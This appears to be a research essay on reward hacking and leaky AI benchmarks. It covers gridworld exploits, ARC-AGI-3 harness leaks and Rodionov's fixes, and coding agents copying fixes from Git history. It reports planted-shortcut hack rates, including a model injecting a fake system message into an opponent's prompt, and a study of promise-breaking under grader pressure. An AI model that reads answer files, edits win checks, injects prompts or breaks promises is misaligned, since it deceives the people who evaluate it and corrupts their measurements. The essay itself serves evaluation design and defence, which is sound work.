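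Two of the games show the results most clearly. In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present, in half the runs. Boat Race is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent should travel clockwise around a track, and it earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction.

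| Model | Absent Supervisor: visible | Absent Supervisor: hidden | Boat Race: visible | Boat Race: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, all four models preferred the short route. They also took it when the supervisor was there to punish them, so they were not exploiting its absence. The prompt showed them no rewards, and they apparently headed for the goal. Their visible reward was still higher than their hidden performance, so it overstated how well they did.

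The figures for Boat Race need some arithmetic. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), which uses the original game, each step costs 1 point and entering an arrow tile correctly earns 3. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows:

$$4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$$

An agent can also step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat. Each two-step loop earns $3 - 2 = 1$ point, so eight steps of looping also earn 4 points. Over 50 steps, either strategy earns about 25 visible points, but the hidden score is roughly 50 for laps and 0 for loops.

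By this measure, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly. None of the others looped consistently, since a looping agent would have had far more than 9 visible points. Çağatan and Zhao show one run in which GPT-5-mini went back and forth over an arrow tile from step 36 onwards, even though its written reasoning described this. That run clearly shows the exploit, but the averages suggest that the weaker models spent much of their time wandering.

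Some of that wandering came from the lack of a stated goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without that instruction. So one model may still need the instruction even when another can infer the task from the grid.

A good hidden score can be misleading too. In another of the games, a tile may shut the agent down, and the agent should not try to prevent this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

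The older agents found flaws through long training on the game itself. The Q\*bert networks trained for ten hours on 400 processors, and the seekers needed 380 million games. The language models had no training on the gridworlds as a task, yet in Absent Supervisor they regularly took the route the designers wanted to rule out. Their training data may have included descriptions of these games, which have been public since 2017, although Çağatan and Zhao withheld the names and rules to make recognition less likely. A designer can therefore no longer assume that an agent needs many attempts to exploit a flaw, at least when the flaw lies on the most obvious route. Bugs that require an unusual series of moves may still be somewhat harder to exploit. When Roth and colleagues planted logical bugs in text games, some were harder than others for models to turn into wins.

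Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The training method runs several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others. Before training, all four models had very poor visible and hidden scores. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 visible points in Boat Race by looping, and their hidden scores ended near 0. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached about 40 visible points and 25 hidden ones.

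Çağatan and Zhao conclude that training fails to improve hidden performance and can make it worse. In their own results, however, training raised the largest model's hidden score considerably, from −62.5 in Absent Supervisor and from about −29 in Boat Race. Visible reward rose further, which opened a gap between the two that had not been there before.

Training worked best in a game where the visible and hidden scores are identical and the layout changes between training and testing. All the models learned to cope with the change. In another game of this type, set on an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ends the game, and because the player loses a point for every step, drowning early loses fewer points than wandering for 50 steps. Only one training run of the largest model produced a model that reliably reached the goal.

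The researchers then tried changing the training by giving the models credit for individual steps, prompting them to explore, showing them more of their own history, and rewarding them for varying their output. None of these changes closed the gap. The researchers attribute this to the models settling on the first strategy that earns reward and never trying the safe one.

The rewards are a simpler explanation. In Boat Race, laps and loops earn the same reward per step, so even a model that tried laps would have no reason to prefer them. In Absent Supervisor, the forbidden route earns more whenever nobody is watching. More exploration cannot solve either problem, but a change to the scoring could. If Boat Race deducted 3 points for stepping backwards off an arrow tile, each loop would lose 2 points, while a lap would still gain 4.

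## Information and access from outside the game

A game with sensible scoring, no bugs and varied levels can still produce a misleading score if the agent can reach the files and programs behind it. When developers play an ARC-AGI-3 game locally, the game's program is in a folder on their machine, next to a small metadata file described in ARC Prize's documentation.

An agent that can open, run and edit files could read the program in this folder to learn the rules. It could identify the game it is playing from the four-character code in the folder and program names. It could also start the program a second time and practise there. With permission to change the file, it could rewrite the check for winning so that every level counted as won. The metadata file can also list the average number of actions for each level, which the agent could use to estimate how short a good solution is.

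None of this requires a flaw in the game, because the rules cover only the moves an agent submits, not other actions such as opening a file.

### What an agent can gain from a leak

| What the agent gains | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | Reading the game's program or a recorded solution | The agent earns credit for rules or moves it did not work out |
| The identity of the game | Finding the game's code in a file name | The agent can look up or recall a solution |
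| Extra free attempts | Trying moves in a second copy of the game | The score leaves out some of the exploration |
| Control over the score | Editing the check for winning or the record of moves | The score need not reflect the agent's play at all |

Outside information varies in how much work it leaves for the agent. An agent that reads the source code, as one of Wu's did, knows the rules but still has to plan its moves. If it has a recording of a successful game, it only has to copy the moves.

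Knowing which game it is playing helps an agent only if it can look up or recall information about that game. Cutting off internet access prevents the agent from looking this information up, but it can still use what it remembers.

Free attempts matter especially under RHAE because it penalises exploration so heavily. Suppose that an agent needs $e$ actions to discover how a level works and then $s$ actions to finish it. If it explores in a second copy, only the $s$ actions count. As long as the score stays below its cap, this multiplies the level score by

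$$\left(\frac{e+s}{s}\right)^2$$

For example, if the human baseline is 20 actions and the agent needs 40 to explore and 20 to finish, an honest run scores (20/60)², or about 11%. If the exploration actions aren't counted, the same agent scores 100%.

Control over the score is potentially the most damaging thing an agent could gain, because it would not have to play well. Wu lists six ways an agent could corrupt a score in the Kepler scaffold. Two provide answers, by reading the game's files or looking the game up online. The other four interfere with scoring: writing a score directly, bypassing the program that submits moves, editing the record of moves, and changing the tools that produce the score. Wu's instructions told agents not to edit the record of moves, but the file system did not prevent it. Wu recalculated the scores of the final runs from that record and found no inflated score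 on any level.

### Rodionov's first precautions

In May 2026, Rodionov published a coding agent for ARC-AGI-3 and an audit of the leaks in earlier versions of the evaluation harness. The agent uses OpenAI's Codex to write a Python model of each game, check the model against past observations and plan moves with it. Because the agent could inspect files and run any code it wrote, Rodionov tried from the beginning to keep outside information from it.

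The agent ran in a Docker container, which gives a program its own files and processes, separate from the rest of the machine. The ARC-AGI-3 software ran behind a server, and the agent sent its moves through a small client program. The prompt did not mention ARC or the game's real name.

The benchmark's official competition mode has some protections. According to ARC Prize's *Competition Mode*, agents must play over the internet, so the game's program is not on their machine. They can start each game only once and cannot see their score during the run.

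Rodionov could not use this mode because it closes a run after 15 minutes without activity and after 24 hours in total. The agent sometimes spent more than 15 minutes revising its model between moves, and a difficult game could take about 48 hours. Rodionov therefore ran the games locally and had to recreate the competition rules in the evaluation harness.

### What the precautions missed

Later audits showed that the agent could still find out what it was playing. "ARC" appeared in comments in some of its container's files and in some environment variables, which are settings that programs on a machine can read. The server also sent the game's real identifier, which the client removed before showing a reply to the agent, but an agent that contacted the server directly could get it. ARC Prize's *Start or reset game instance* similarly lists the game's identifier as a required part of every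 reply from ARC Prize's own interface.

A third route was through the controller, the script that sends prompts to the agent. Rodionov's set-up passed the game's real name to this script as a command-line argument, so the agent could find the name by running `ps`, a standard command that lists running programs and their arguments.

The container also had open internet access, and Codex's web search was switched on, so an agent that found the game's name could search for a solution.

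Rodionov observed two kinds of unwanted behaviour. In one, the agent worked out which game it was playing and searched the web for public scorecards or recorded solutions. In the other, it started a second game client and used it to try out moves that did not count towards its score. The second method worked only in local play.

### The affected runs

An audit of the older runs found one clear case of a lookup, in which an agent using GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort appears to have downloaded a scorecard or related material for the game dc22. In an even older run, an agent using GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second client. In several other runs, agents tried to search the web but apparently found nothing useful.

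Rodionov finds no strong evidence that the old agent benefited much from the leaks, except in the dc22 run. This is a reasonable reading of the records, but it doesn't prove that the other runs were unaffected. An agent might see a game's name in a file and remember something about the game without leaving much trace.

Rodionov discarded every result from the vulnerable versions, not only the runs with visible problems. The dc22 run remains in the public repository so that others can examine it, but it doesn't count toward any reported score.

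The audit doesn't give that run's score, so the effect of the download is unknown. The game was evidently hard for the model. In the later, clean results, GPT-5.5 at high effort took 1,586 actions on dc22 without finishing a level. However, GPT-5.4 finished four of the game's six levels, so luck also plays a large part in a single run.

### How Rodionov closed the leaks

| Leak | Repair |
|---|---|
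| "ARC" in comments and environment variables | Removed all references to ARC from the agent's container |
| Real game name available from the server | Removed the name from everything the agent could request |
| Real game name in the controller's launch command | Removed the name from process arguments |
| Open internet access | Allowed connections only to OpenAI's services, through a separate proxy |
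| Codex web search | Switched it off |
| Second game client | Made the server reject it, even in local play |

Looking up a solution requires both the game's name and a way to search. Rodionov removed both, so an agent still could not look up a solution if only one of these repairs failed.

Rodionov says that these controls are not a formal proof of security. A capable agent might edit its own configuration or source code to switch web search back on. The proxy would probably not prevent this, because OpenAI's servers carry out Codex's searches and the agent has to reach those servers to work. Rodionov had not seen an agent try this, and one that succeeded would still not know what to search for.

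Rodionov's July 2026 follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, used the repaired evaluation harness and identified the same remaining route. It also discusses memorisation, which no network restriction can prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most elaborate version of the agent finished every level of the public games and scored about 99%. OpenAI released that model after the games became public, so its training data may have included material about them. Removing the names gives the model fewer cues, but it could still recognise a game from the grid.

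By October 2026, Rodionov had changed the design again. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a set-up that runs the agent and the game in separate containers and gives the agent a random alias instead of the game's identifier. Each server can start its game only once. Rodionov again warns that these measures do not formally guarantee security.

### The restart quirk

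The RESET command created another gap in local play. It normally restarts the current level, but according to ARC Prize's documentation, it restarts the whole game if the player has taken no action since the last change of level. Two RESETs in a row therefore always produce a fresh game. An agent could use this to replay levels it had already solved and finish them in fewer moves.

In competition mode, a whole-game restart is supposed to become an ordinary level restart. The changelog in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* lists a fix on 17 April 2026 for full restarts that were still occurring in that mode.

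Rodionov did not allow whole-game restarts, but the local software did. The evaluation therefore scored each run only up to the first such restart.

This happened once in the reported results, when GPT-5.4 was playing s5i5. The agent had finished five of the game's eight levels and received 41.67%. That is exactly the maximum for five levels:

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5}{1+2+\dots+8} = \frac{15}{36} \approx 41.67\%$$

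The agent had earned full credit for the levels it finished, so a restart could not have improved its score on them. Under Rodionov's rule, the restart prevented it from attempting the last three levels.

### The cleaned results

With the known leaks closed, the May agent played each of the 25 public games once with each model, at high reasoning effort. It finished 15 games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, and finished eight and scored 41.29% with GPT-5.4.

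These figures do not measure how much the leaks had raised earlier scores, because Rodionov did not publish a matched comparison. On tn36, GPT-5.5 scored 74.98% in the clean run, much higher than Rodionov had usually seen with the vulnerable versions. Both figures are also based on single runs, and scores on the same game can vary widely.

Technical problems such as service outages or usage limits ended seven of the 25 GPT-5.5 runs early, which lowered some scores. Rodionov kept the scores those runs had reached instead of starting them again. Replacing the interrupted runs would have removed low scores more often than high ones, because runs in which the agent struggles tend to last longer and so have more chances to break down.

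### Why simpler agents used leaks more often

The leaks were most visible during ablation experiments, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Rodionov noticed that simpler agents, with fewer constraints on their behaviour, were more likely to use unintended channels. This is an informal observation, since the audit gives no rates for the different agents. The audit also does not explain the pattern.

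The full agent has more prescribed work than a simpler agent. Its instructions require it to run checking programs after each change to its model of the game, and the controller repeatedly prompts it to simplify that model. A simpler agent decides for itself what to do next and may choose to look around the machine.

A stolen solution is also less useful to the full agent, whose instructions require it to build a program that reproduces the frames it has observed. A list of winning moves does not include the rules behind those frames. A second copy of the game would still help the agent build this program, because the agent could use it to collect as many extra observations as it wanted.

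An agent given fewer tools may also search for the ones it lacks. Wu encountered this when trying to measure how much the Kepler scaffold contributed to its scores. The six agents in the control group were given only a basic program for observing the game and another for acting in it. The scaffold's other tools were still on the same disk, and all six agents found them. Three copied the tools into their own folders, and the others wrote short programs that ran the originals. Each agent used the tools at least 92 times, and one used them 9,148 times.

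The comparison was therefore between agents that all had the scaffold's tools. Wu withdrew a published claim that the scaffold's net advantage was "roughly zero". The case shows that removing something from an agent's folder may lead the agent to search elsewhere. It does not prove that simpler agents explore more, since agents that already have the tools have no reason to look for them.

If simpler agents use leaks more often, a leaky evaluation harness will inflate their scores relative to those of more elaborate agents. Rodionov's early experiments suggested that simpler agents might perform about as well as the full one, but those experiments used the vulnerable versions, so they could not settle the question.

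The July study repeated the comparison with the leaks closed, using four versions of the agent. The simplest only had to keep a written description of the game. The most elaborate also had to maintain a working program of the game, simplify it when prompted and check it against every recorded frame. All four could still write and run code.

| Model and reasoning effort | Simplest agent | Most elaborate agent |
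|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16% | 39.16% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67% | 53.72% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85% | 65.64% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51% | 74.78% |

The elaborate agent scored 2 to 13 points higher each time, though with one run per game, the smallest gaps could be due to chance. The early impression was therefore partly right, because a simple agent can come close to the elaborate one without the known leaks, at least with the stronger model.

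### A parallel from coding tests

Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness when the task is to repair or extend an existing project, because the finished code may still be somewhere on the machine. Automated tests check only whether the code works, so a model can pass them by copying the finished code.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports several examples from training and testing language models on programming tasks. In one, a model had to fix a fault in Django, a framework for building websites. The project used Git, which stores earlier versions of a project's files. The model used Git's `show` command to retrieve the official fix, then changed the faulty function and checked the result.

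Other models found leftover copies of the missing code. One took it from a folder that Python creates when it packages a project. Another recovered it from a second copy of the source directory and fixed the errors that appeared when it moved the code. Models also found finished code in package archives and software installers' caches.

Zhang and colleagues measured this behaviour in one early training run, on tasks that required models to add features to existing software. Models recovered existing code in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. These two figures are enough to compare the success rates of attempts with and without copying:

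$$\frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

An attempt that used existing code was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that did not. Copying may not account for the whole difference, since the projects with leftover copies could have been easier. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so training on these tasks could teach a model to look for copies in future ones.

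The rates do not apply to Rodionov's experiments, which did not train the models on the games. But a leak can work the same way there, because a game's check for winning accepts a winning sequence of moves whether the agent copied it or worked it out.

Zhang and colleagues removed the Git history that exposed fixes, along with the build folders, installed copies and duplicate source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so that a model could not earn a reward by changing the tests.

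## How often models take a shortcut that is open to them

In the programming tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, models recovered existing code in about one attempt in eight. That rate depends partly on the test's exploitability, or whether it contains a shortcut that works, since a model cannot copy code that isn't there. It also depends on the model's propensity, or how readily it takes an available shortcut.

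The hack rate, the share of runs in which an agent uses an unintended shortcut, combines the two:

$$\text{hack rate} = e \times f \times u$$

An agent's hack rate is $e \times f \times u$, where $e$ is the share of runs that contain a working shortcut, $f$ is the chance that the agent finds it, and $u$ is the chance that the agent uses it once found. Suppose half of a benchmark's games have a readable answer file, and an agent finds the file in 40% of those games and opens it in half of the games where it finds it. Its hack rate is 10%. Designers can lower $e$ by repairing the games. The value of $f$ depends on the agent's skill and how much it looks around, so only $u$ measures its willingness to use a shortcut.

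Exploitable tests also make comparisons between models unfair. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that loopholes penalise models that keep more closely to the intent of the instructions. If two models can each win 50 of 100 games honestly, but one wins 20 more by reading the answer file, that model scores 70 and looks like the better player.

### Games with planted shortcuts

To measure how often models take a shortcut, researchers need games that are known to contain one. In May 2026 Roth and colleagues released Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of 21 text games for one or two players. Each game runs inside a wrapper, a layer of software that handles every action the agent takes. The wrapper gives the agent a mock file system containing harmless files and planted shortcuts. It records a hack whenever an action meets a fixed condition, so nobody has to read and judge transcripts.

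The set has four types of shortcut. The rates below cover 12 models.

| Shortcut | What counts as a hack | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Reading a file that contains the answer | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Logical bug | Exploiting a flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's prompt | Opening a file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
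| Editing the opponent's prompt | Writing text that the opponent will see on its turn | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The bugs differ from game to game. In Wordle, the program completes a short guess with letters from the secret word, so an agent can guess one letter and the game supplies the other four. Tower of Hanoi accepts a large disk on top of a smaller one. An agent can discover these bugs by reading the game's source code, which is in the mock file system, or by trying an invalid move and noticing that the game accepts it. Accidental discoveries may partly explain the high average, but the bug tests also use fewer games than the answer-file tests, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

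Each model played every game in five series of three, and remembered the earlier games in a series. Let $H_n$ equal 1 if the agent used any planted shortcut in game $n$ of a series of $N$ games, and 0 otherwise. Roth and colleagues define the hack rate as the probability that this happens at least once:

$$\text{HR} = P(H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_N \geq 1)$$

A series counts as hacked if the agent used a shortcut in at least one of its three games. Overall, an average of 17.2% of series were hacked, so the share of individual games with a hack is between 5.7% and 17.2%.

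No model was consistently good or bad across the shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited bugs least often but edited its opponent's prompt most often; excluding this model would lower the average editing rate from 3.8% to 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini never used three of the four shortcuts but exploited bugs in 40% of its series. The samples are small, however. Each model played about 25 series across the five games in the bug test, so a single series changes its rate by 4 percentage points. Chance could easily produce the gap between 28% and 40% on exploiting bugs, but not the gap between 0% and 60% on reading prompts.

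In two-player games, agents have an innocent reason to look through the file system, because the prompt mentions that it holds summaries of earlier matches. The planted files are in the same group of folders, so an agent that opens one may have started out looking for the summaries. Editing the opponent's prompt is harder to excuse. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the file and decided to plant a fake system message telling its opponent to accept any offer, "even if it gives them $0.00".

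### Difficulty, concealment and instructions

Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models. To make the games harder, they cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. A longer game gives an agent more chances to come across a bug, which may explain part of the rise in the Tower of Hanoi, but it would not explain a rise in Wordle, where the harder version is shorter. In one two-guess game, a model read the source code, spotted the padding bug, and also opened the answer file.

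This result matters for anyone who runs ARC-AGI-3 with the game files within the agent's reach, because the benchmark is hard by design. An agent is most likely to look for a shortcut in the games it finds hardest to win honestly.

The researchers also varied how well they hid the file containing the Wordle answer, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it and placing it among many folders. The hack rate fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location and in no run otherwise, even when it was in the agent's home folder and a simple listing would have revealed it. These two models could look perfectly honest in a test that hid the file slightly better, but their hack rate was zero because of a low $f$, the chance of finding the shortcut. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of $f$, because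 a model may take the prompt's mention of the file as permission to open it.

Telling models to follow the rules lowered the hack rate, and forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour lowered it further, but not to zero. Prompts that promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, or warned the model that its existence depended on winning, had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under the stronger pressure, which Roth and colleagues call counterintuitive. Perhaps the models took a threat of replacement over a word game as a sign of a test, though the experiment does not show that. In the two-player games, describing the opponent as very weak or cutting-edge made almost no difference to the hack rate.

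In the memory experiment, three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before they first read the answer file, but rarely stopped reading it after that. After the first hack, the model knows where the file is, so $f$ is close to 1 and the shortcut takes almost no effort. This could explain the repetition more simply than Roth and colleagues' description of hacking as "addictive", so the repetition doesn't show that hacking made the model more willing to hack. Under either explanation, a test with one short game will underestimate how often an agent hacks over a long session.

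### Win rates without the hacked games

Roth and colleagues also wanted to know how well the models play when they do not hack. Let $W_n$ equal 1 if the agent wins game $n$. The hack-free win rate is

$$\text{HF-WR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(W_n = 1 \mid H_n = 0)$$

The score is presented as a measure of a model's ability to solve the task without hacking, but it covers only games in which the model did not hack. Models hack more when a game is hard, so the score tends to leave out the hard games.

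Suppose a model plays 50 easy games, of which it can win 90% honestly, and 50 hard ones, of which it can win 20%. Its honest win rate is 55%. If it reads the answer file in 40 of the hard games, excluding those games leaves 50 easy and 10 hard ones, with 45 + 2 = 47 wins, for a hack-free win rate of 78%. The hack-free rate can also be too high when all the games are equally difficult, if the model opens the file only when it is about to lose. If it mostly hacks games it would have won anyway, the rate is too low.

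Hack-free win rates are hard to compare between models that hack at different rates. In the games with a hidden solution, GPT-5.4 never read the solution file, so its 60% win rate covers every game it played. Grok 4.1 Fast has a higher hack-free win rate, 66%, but it hacked in more than half of its series and that rate covers only the remaining games, so the two figures do not show which model plays better.

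If an agent hacks a share $h$ of its games and wins a share $w$ of the others, its honest win rate over all games is at least $(1-h)w$, if it would have lost every hacked game, and at most $(1-h)w + h$, if it would have won them all. In the example above, these limits are 47% and 87%, too far apart to be much use. Researchers can measure the honest win rate directly by having the agent play the same games again with the shortcuts removed, as Wu did with one ARC-AGI-3 game.

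### The same method on coding tasks

A follow-up study, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), extended the method beyond games to 89 coding and command-line tasks. The researchers added to each task a folder named "admin" that held the official solution and the tests, and monitoring software logged every access to these files. They ran five agents under five sets of instructions, three of which appear here.

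| Model | No added instruction | General warning about shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition, because a designer who knew about the folder could delete it. The warning roughly halved the hack rate for four models but did not work on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) likewise found that instructions reduced cheating on security tasks from 33.0% to 8.5%.

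Agents hacked more on harder tasks here too. With the general warning in place, half of the agents' first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. Many agents therefore did not wait for an honest attempt to fail before hacking.

These rates are a lower limit on hacking because the monitoring software records only the planted shortcuts. They may overstate bad intent, though. The researchers say a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the text they reproduce only describes what the folder contains. In one run without any added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. That run counts toward the hack rate just as it would have if the agent had concealed what it did.

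Roth and colleagues tested all of these models except Gemini on two other benchmarks of the same kind of behaviour. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description and only a cheat can pass, the models hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie they hacked at most 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes figures from the evaluation organisation METR in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. The lowest rate in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is 0%. A model's propensity to hack evidently varies between benchmarks, so a designer can't assume that a rate measured on one of them will hold in a new game.

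### Reasoning training

In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied what makes some models more likely than others to take shortcuts, using eight settings, three that involve coding and five that do not. None is a game, but several have a stated goal and a visible score, as games do. In one, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale. In another, a programming problem includes one incorrect test, which a model can pass only by writing wrong code. In a third, a multiple-choice question states that a particular wrong answer will earn the most points.

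In the customer service setting, the agent should send every customer a link for rating its work. A missing link could be an oversight, so the researchers compare how often the agent leaves it out for angry and for friendly customers. If it leaves out the link for 30% of the angry customers and 10% of the friendly ones, the hack rate is the difference, 20%.

Every leading model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 exploited them the most, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 the least.

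To isolate the effect of training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by using reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The hack rate was higher for the second model in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms (a rise from 10% to 27% would count as 170%). The smallest increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. The next smallest was 56%, between DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

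The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and only 43% in the others. The training had included many mathematics and coding problems, so the models may have learned to exploit tests of that kind. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models often could not get far enough in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, to exploit them. Data entry is one of the three coding settings, so improved skill probably accounts for a good deal of the 301%. The 43% may be better evidence of increased willingness, since picking the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes no skill. It is unclear from the study whether the models had practised exploits during training or learning to reason made them better at noticing loopholes.

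More reasoning at test time had a smaller effect. All six models had higher hack rates at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model also had at least one setting where the rate went down. The two Claude models hacked as much or more with no reasoning. At higher effort they recorded fewer invalid sales, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more.

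The researchers tried two remedies. In the settings where the honest task is impossible, they gave the model an alternative, such as skipping the item or stopping. This greatly reduced hacking by OpenAI's and xAI's models but did not help the others overall. In data entry, it brought the hacking rate below 3% for every model except Grok, which still hacked 7% of the time. The researchers also tried forbidding the specific exploit, which nearly eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on the programming problems. This second remedy works only for exploits the designer has already thought of.

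### Much lower rates in the newest models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports far lower figures for some recent models. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian-language news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

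The figure of about 1% comes from newer models than the 17.2% average in TextArena, but also from different tasks and a different definition of cheating, so the two numbers do not show that hacking has fallen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) uses scenarios in 11 environments, repeats each variant five times, and includes crossing a boundary that the agent should respect in its definition of cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is harmful, but it is not the kind of shortcut that would raise a score in a puzzle game.

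Comparisons within the tracker are safer, at least where the gap is large. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its behaviour. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it less likely that the low scores come from practice on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on security tasks and thinks that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, and not only on how capable it is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

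Even a very low rate does not make an exploitable benchmark safe. Suppose that all 110 hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 had an open shortcut, and that GPT-6.2 Astra took it with a probability of 0.8% in each game. The chance of at least one affected game would be

$$1 - 0.992^{110} \approx 59\%$$

One affected game out of 110 could change the benchmark score by less than 1 point, so the result would still be usable. At the rate Gemini 3.8 Flash takes shortcuts, about 69 games would be affected, and the score would mean very little.

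### Better aims or better guesses

A model may have a low hack rate because it is trying to do the task as intended, or because it is trying to please its grader and has learned that the grader penalises shortcuts. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader does penalise shortcuts.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, call the second tendency reward-seeking. They measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader:

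1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. They give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences.
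4. They compare how often each copy shows the behaviour.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would be easier, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. When the researchers tried it with GPT-5.5, the model recognised the test and wrote the code that users would prefer. The documents need to describe two parties with conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned what one party wanted tended to assume the others wanted it too.

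Let $R_1$ be the rate of the behaviour in the copy that believes the grader rewards it, and $R_2$ the rate in the copy that believes the grader rewards the opposite. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Log-odds allow fair comparisons between common and rare behaviours. A value near zero means that beliefs about the grader make no difference.

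To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. However, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model did already favour the grader. Still, the result suggests that changes between versions of a model are more reliable than a single measurement.

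They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its work without it.

| Stage of training | Breaks promise if grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | $\Delta$ |
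|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

One copy of the late model broke its promise 9% of the time. The other, which had the same training except for the documents, broke it almost 90% of the time, so the 9% alone is poor evidence that the late model usually keeps its word. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model can falsify a report. Sensitivity to the grader also rose during training on matters of coding style, where no behaviour is right or wrong, though the rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

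Training a model to hack had a similar effect. On one of these style choices, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to exploit tests. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift grew from 2 points to 15 after such training. These results link reward-seeking to the behaviour that benchmarks record as hacking.

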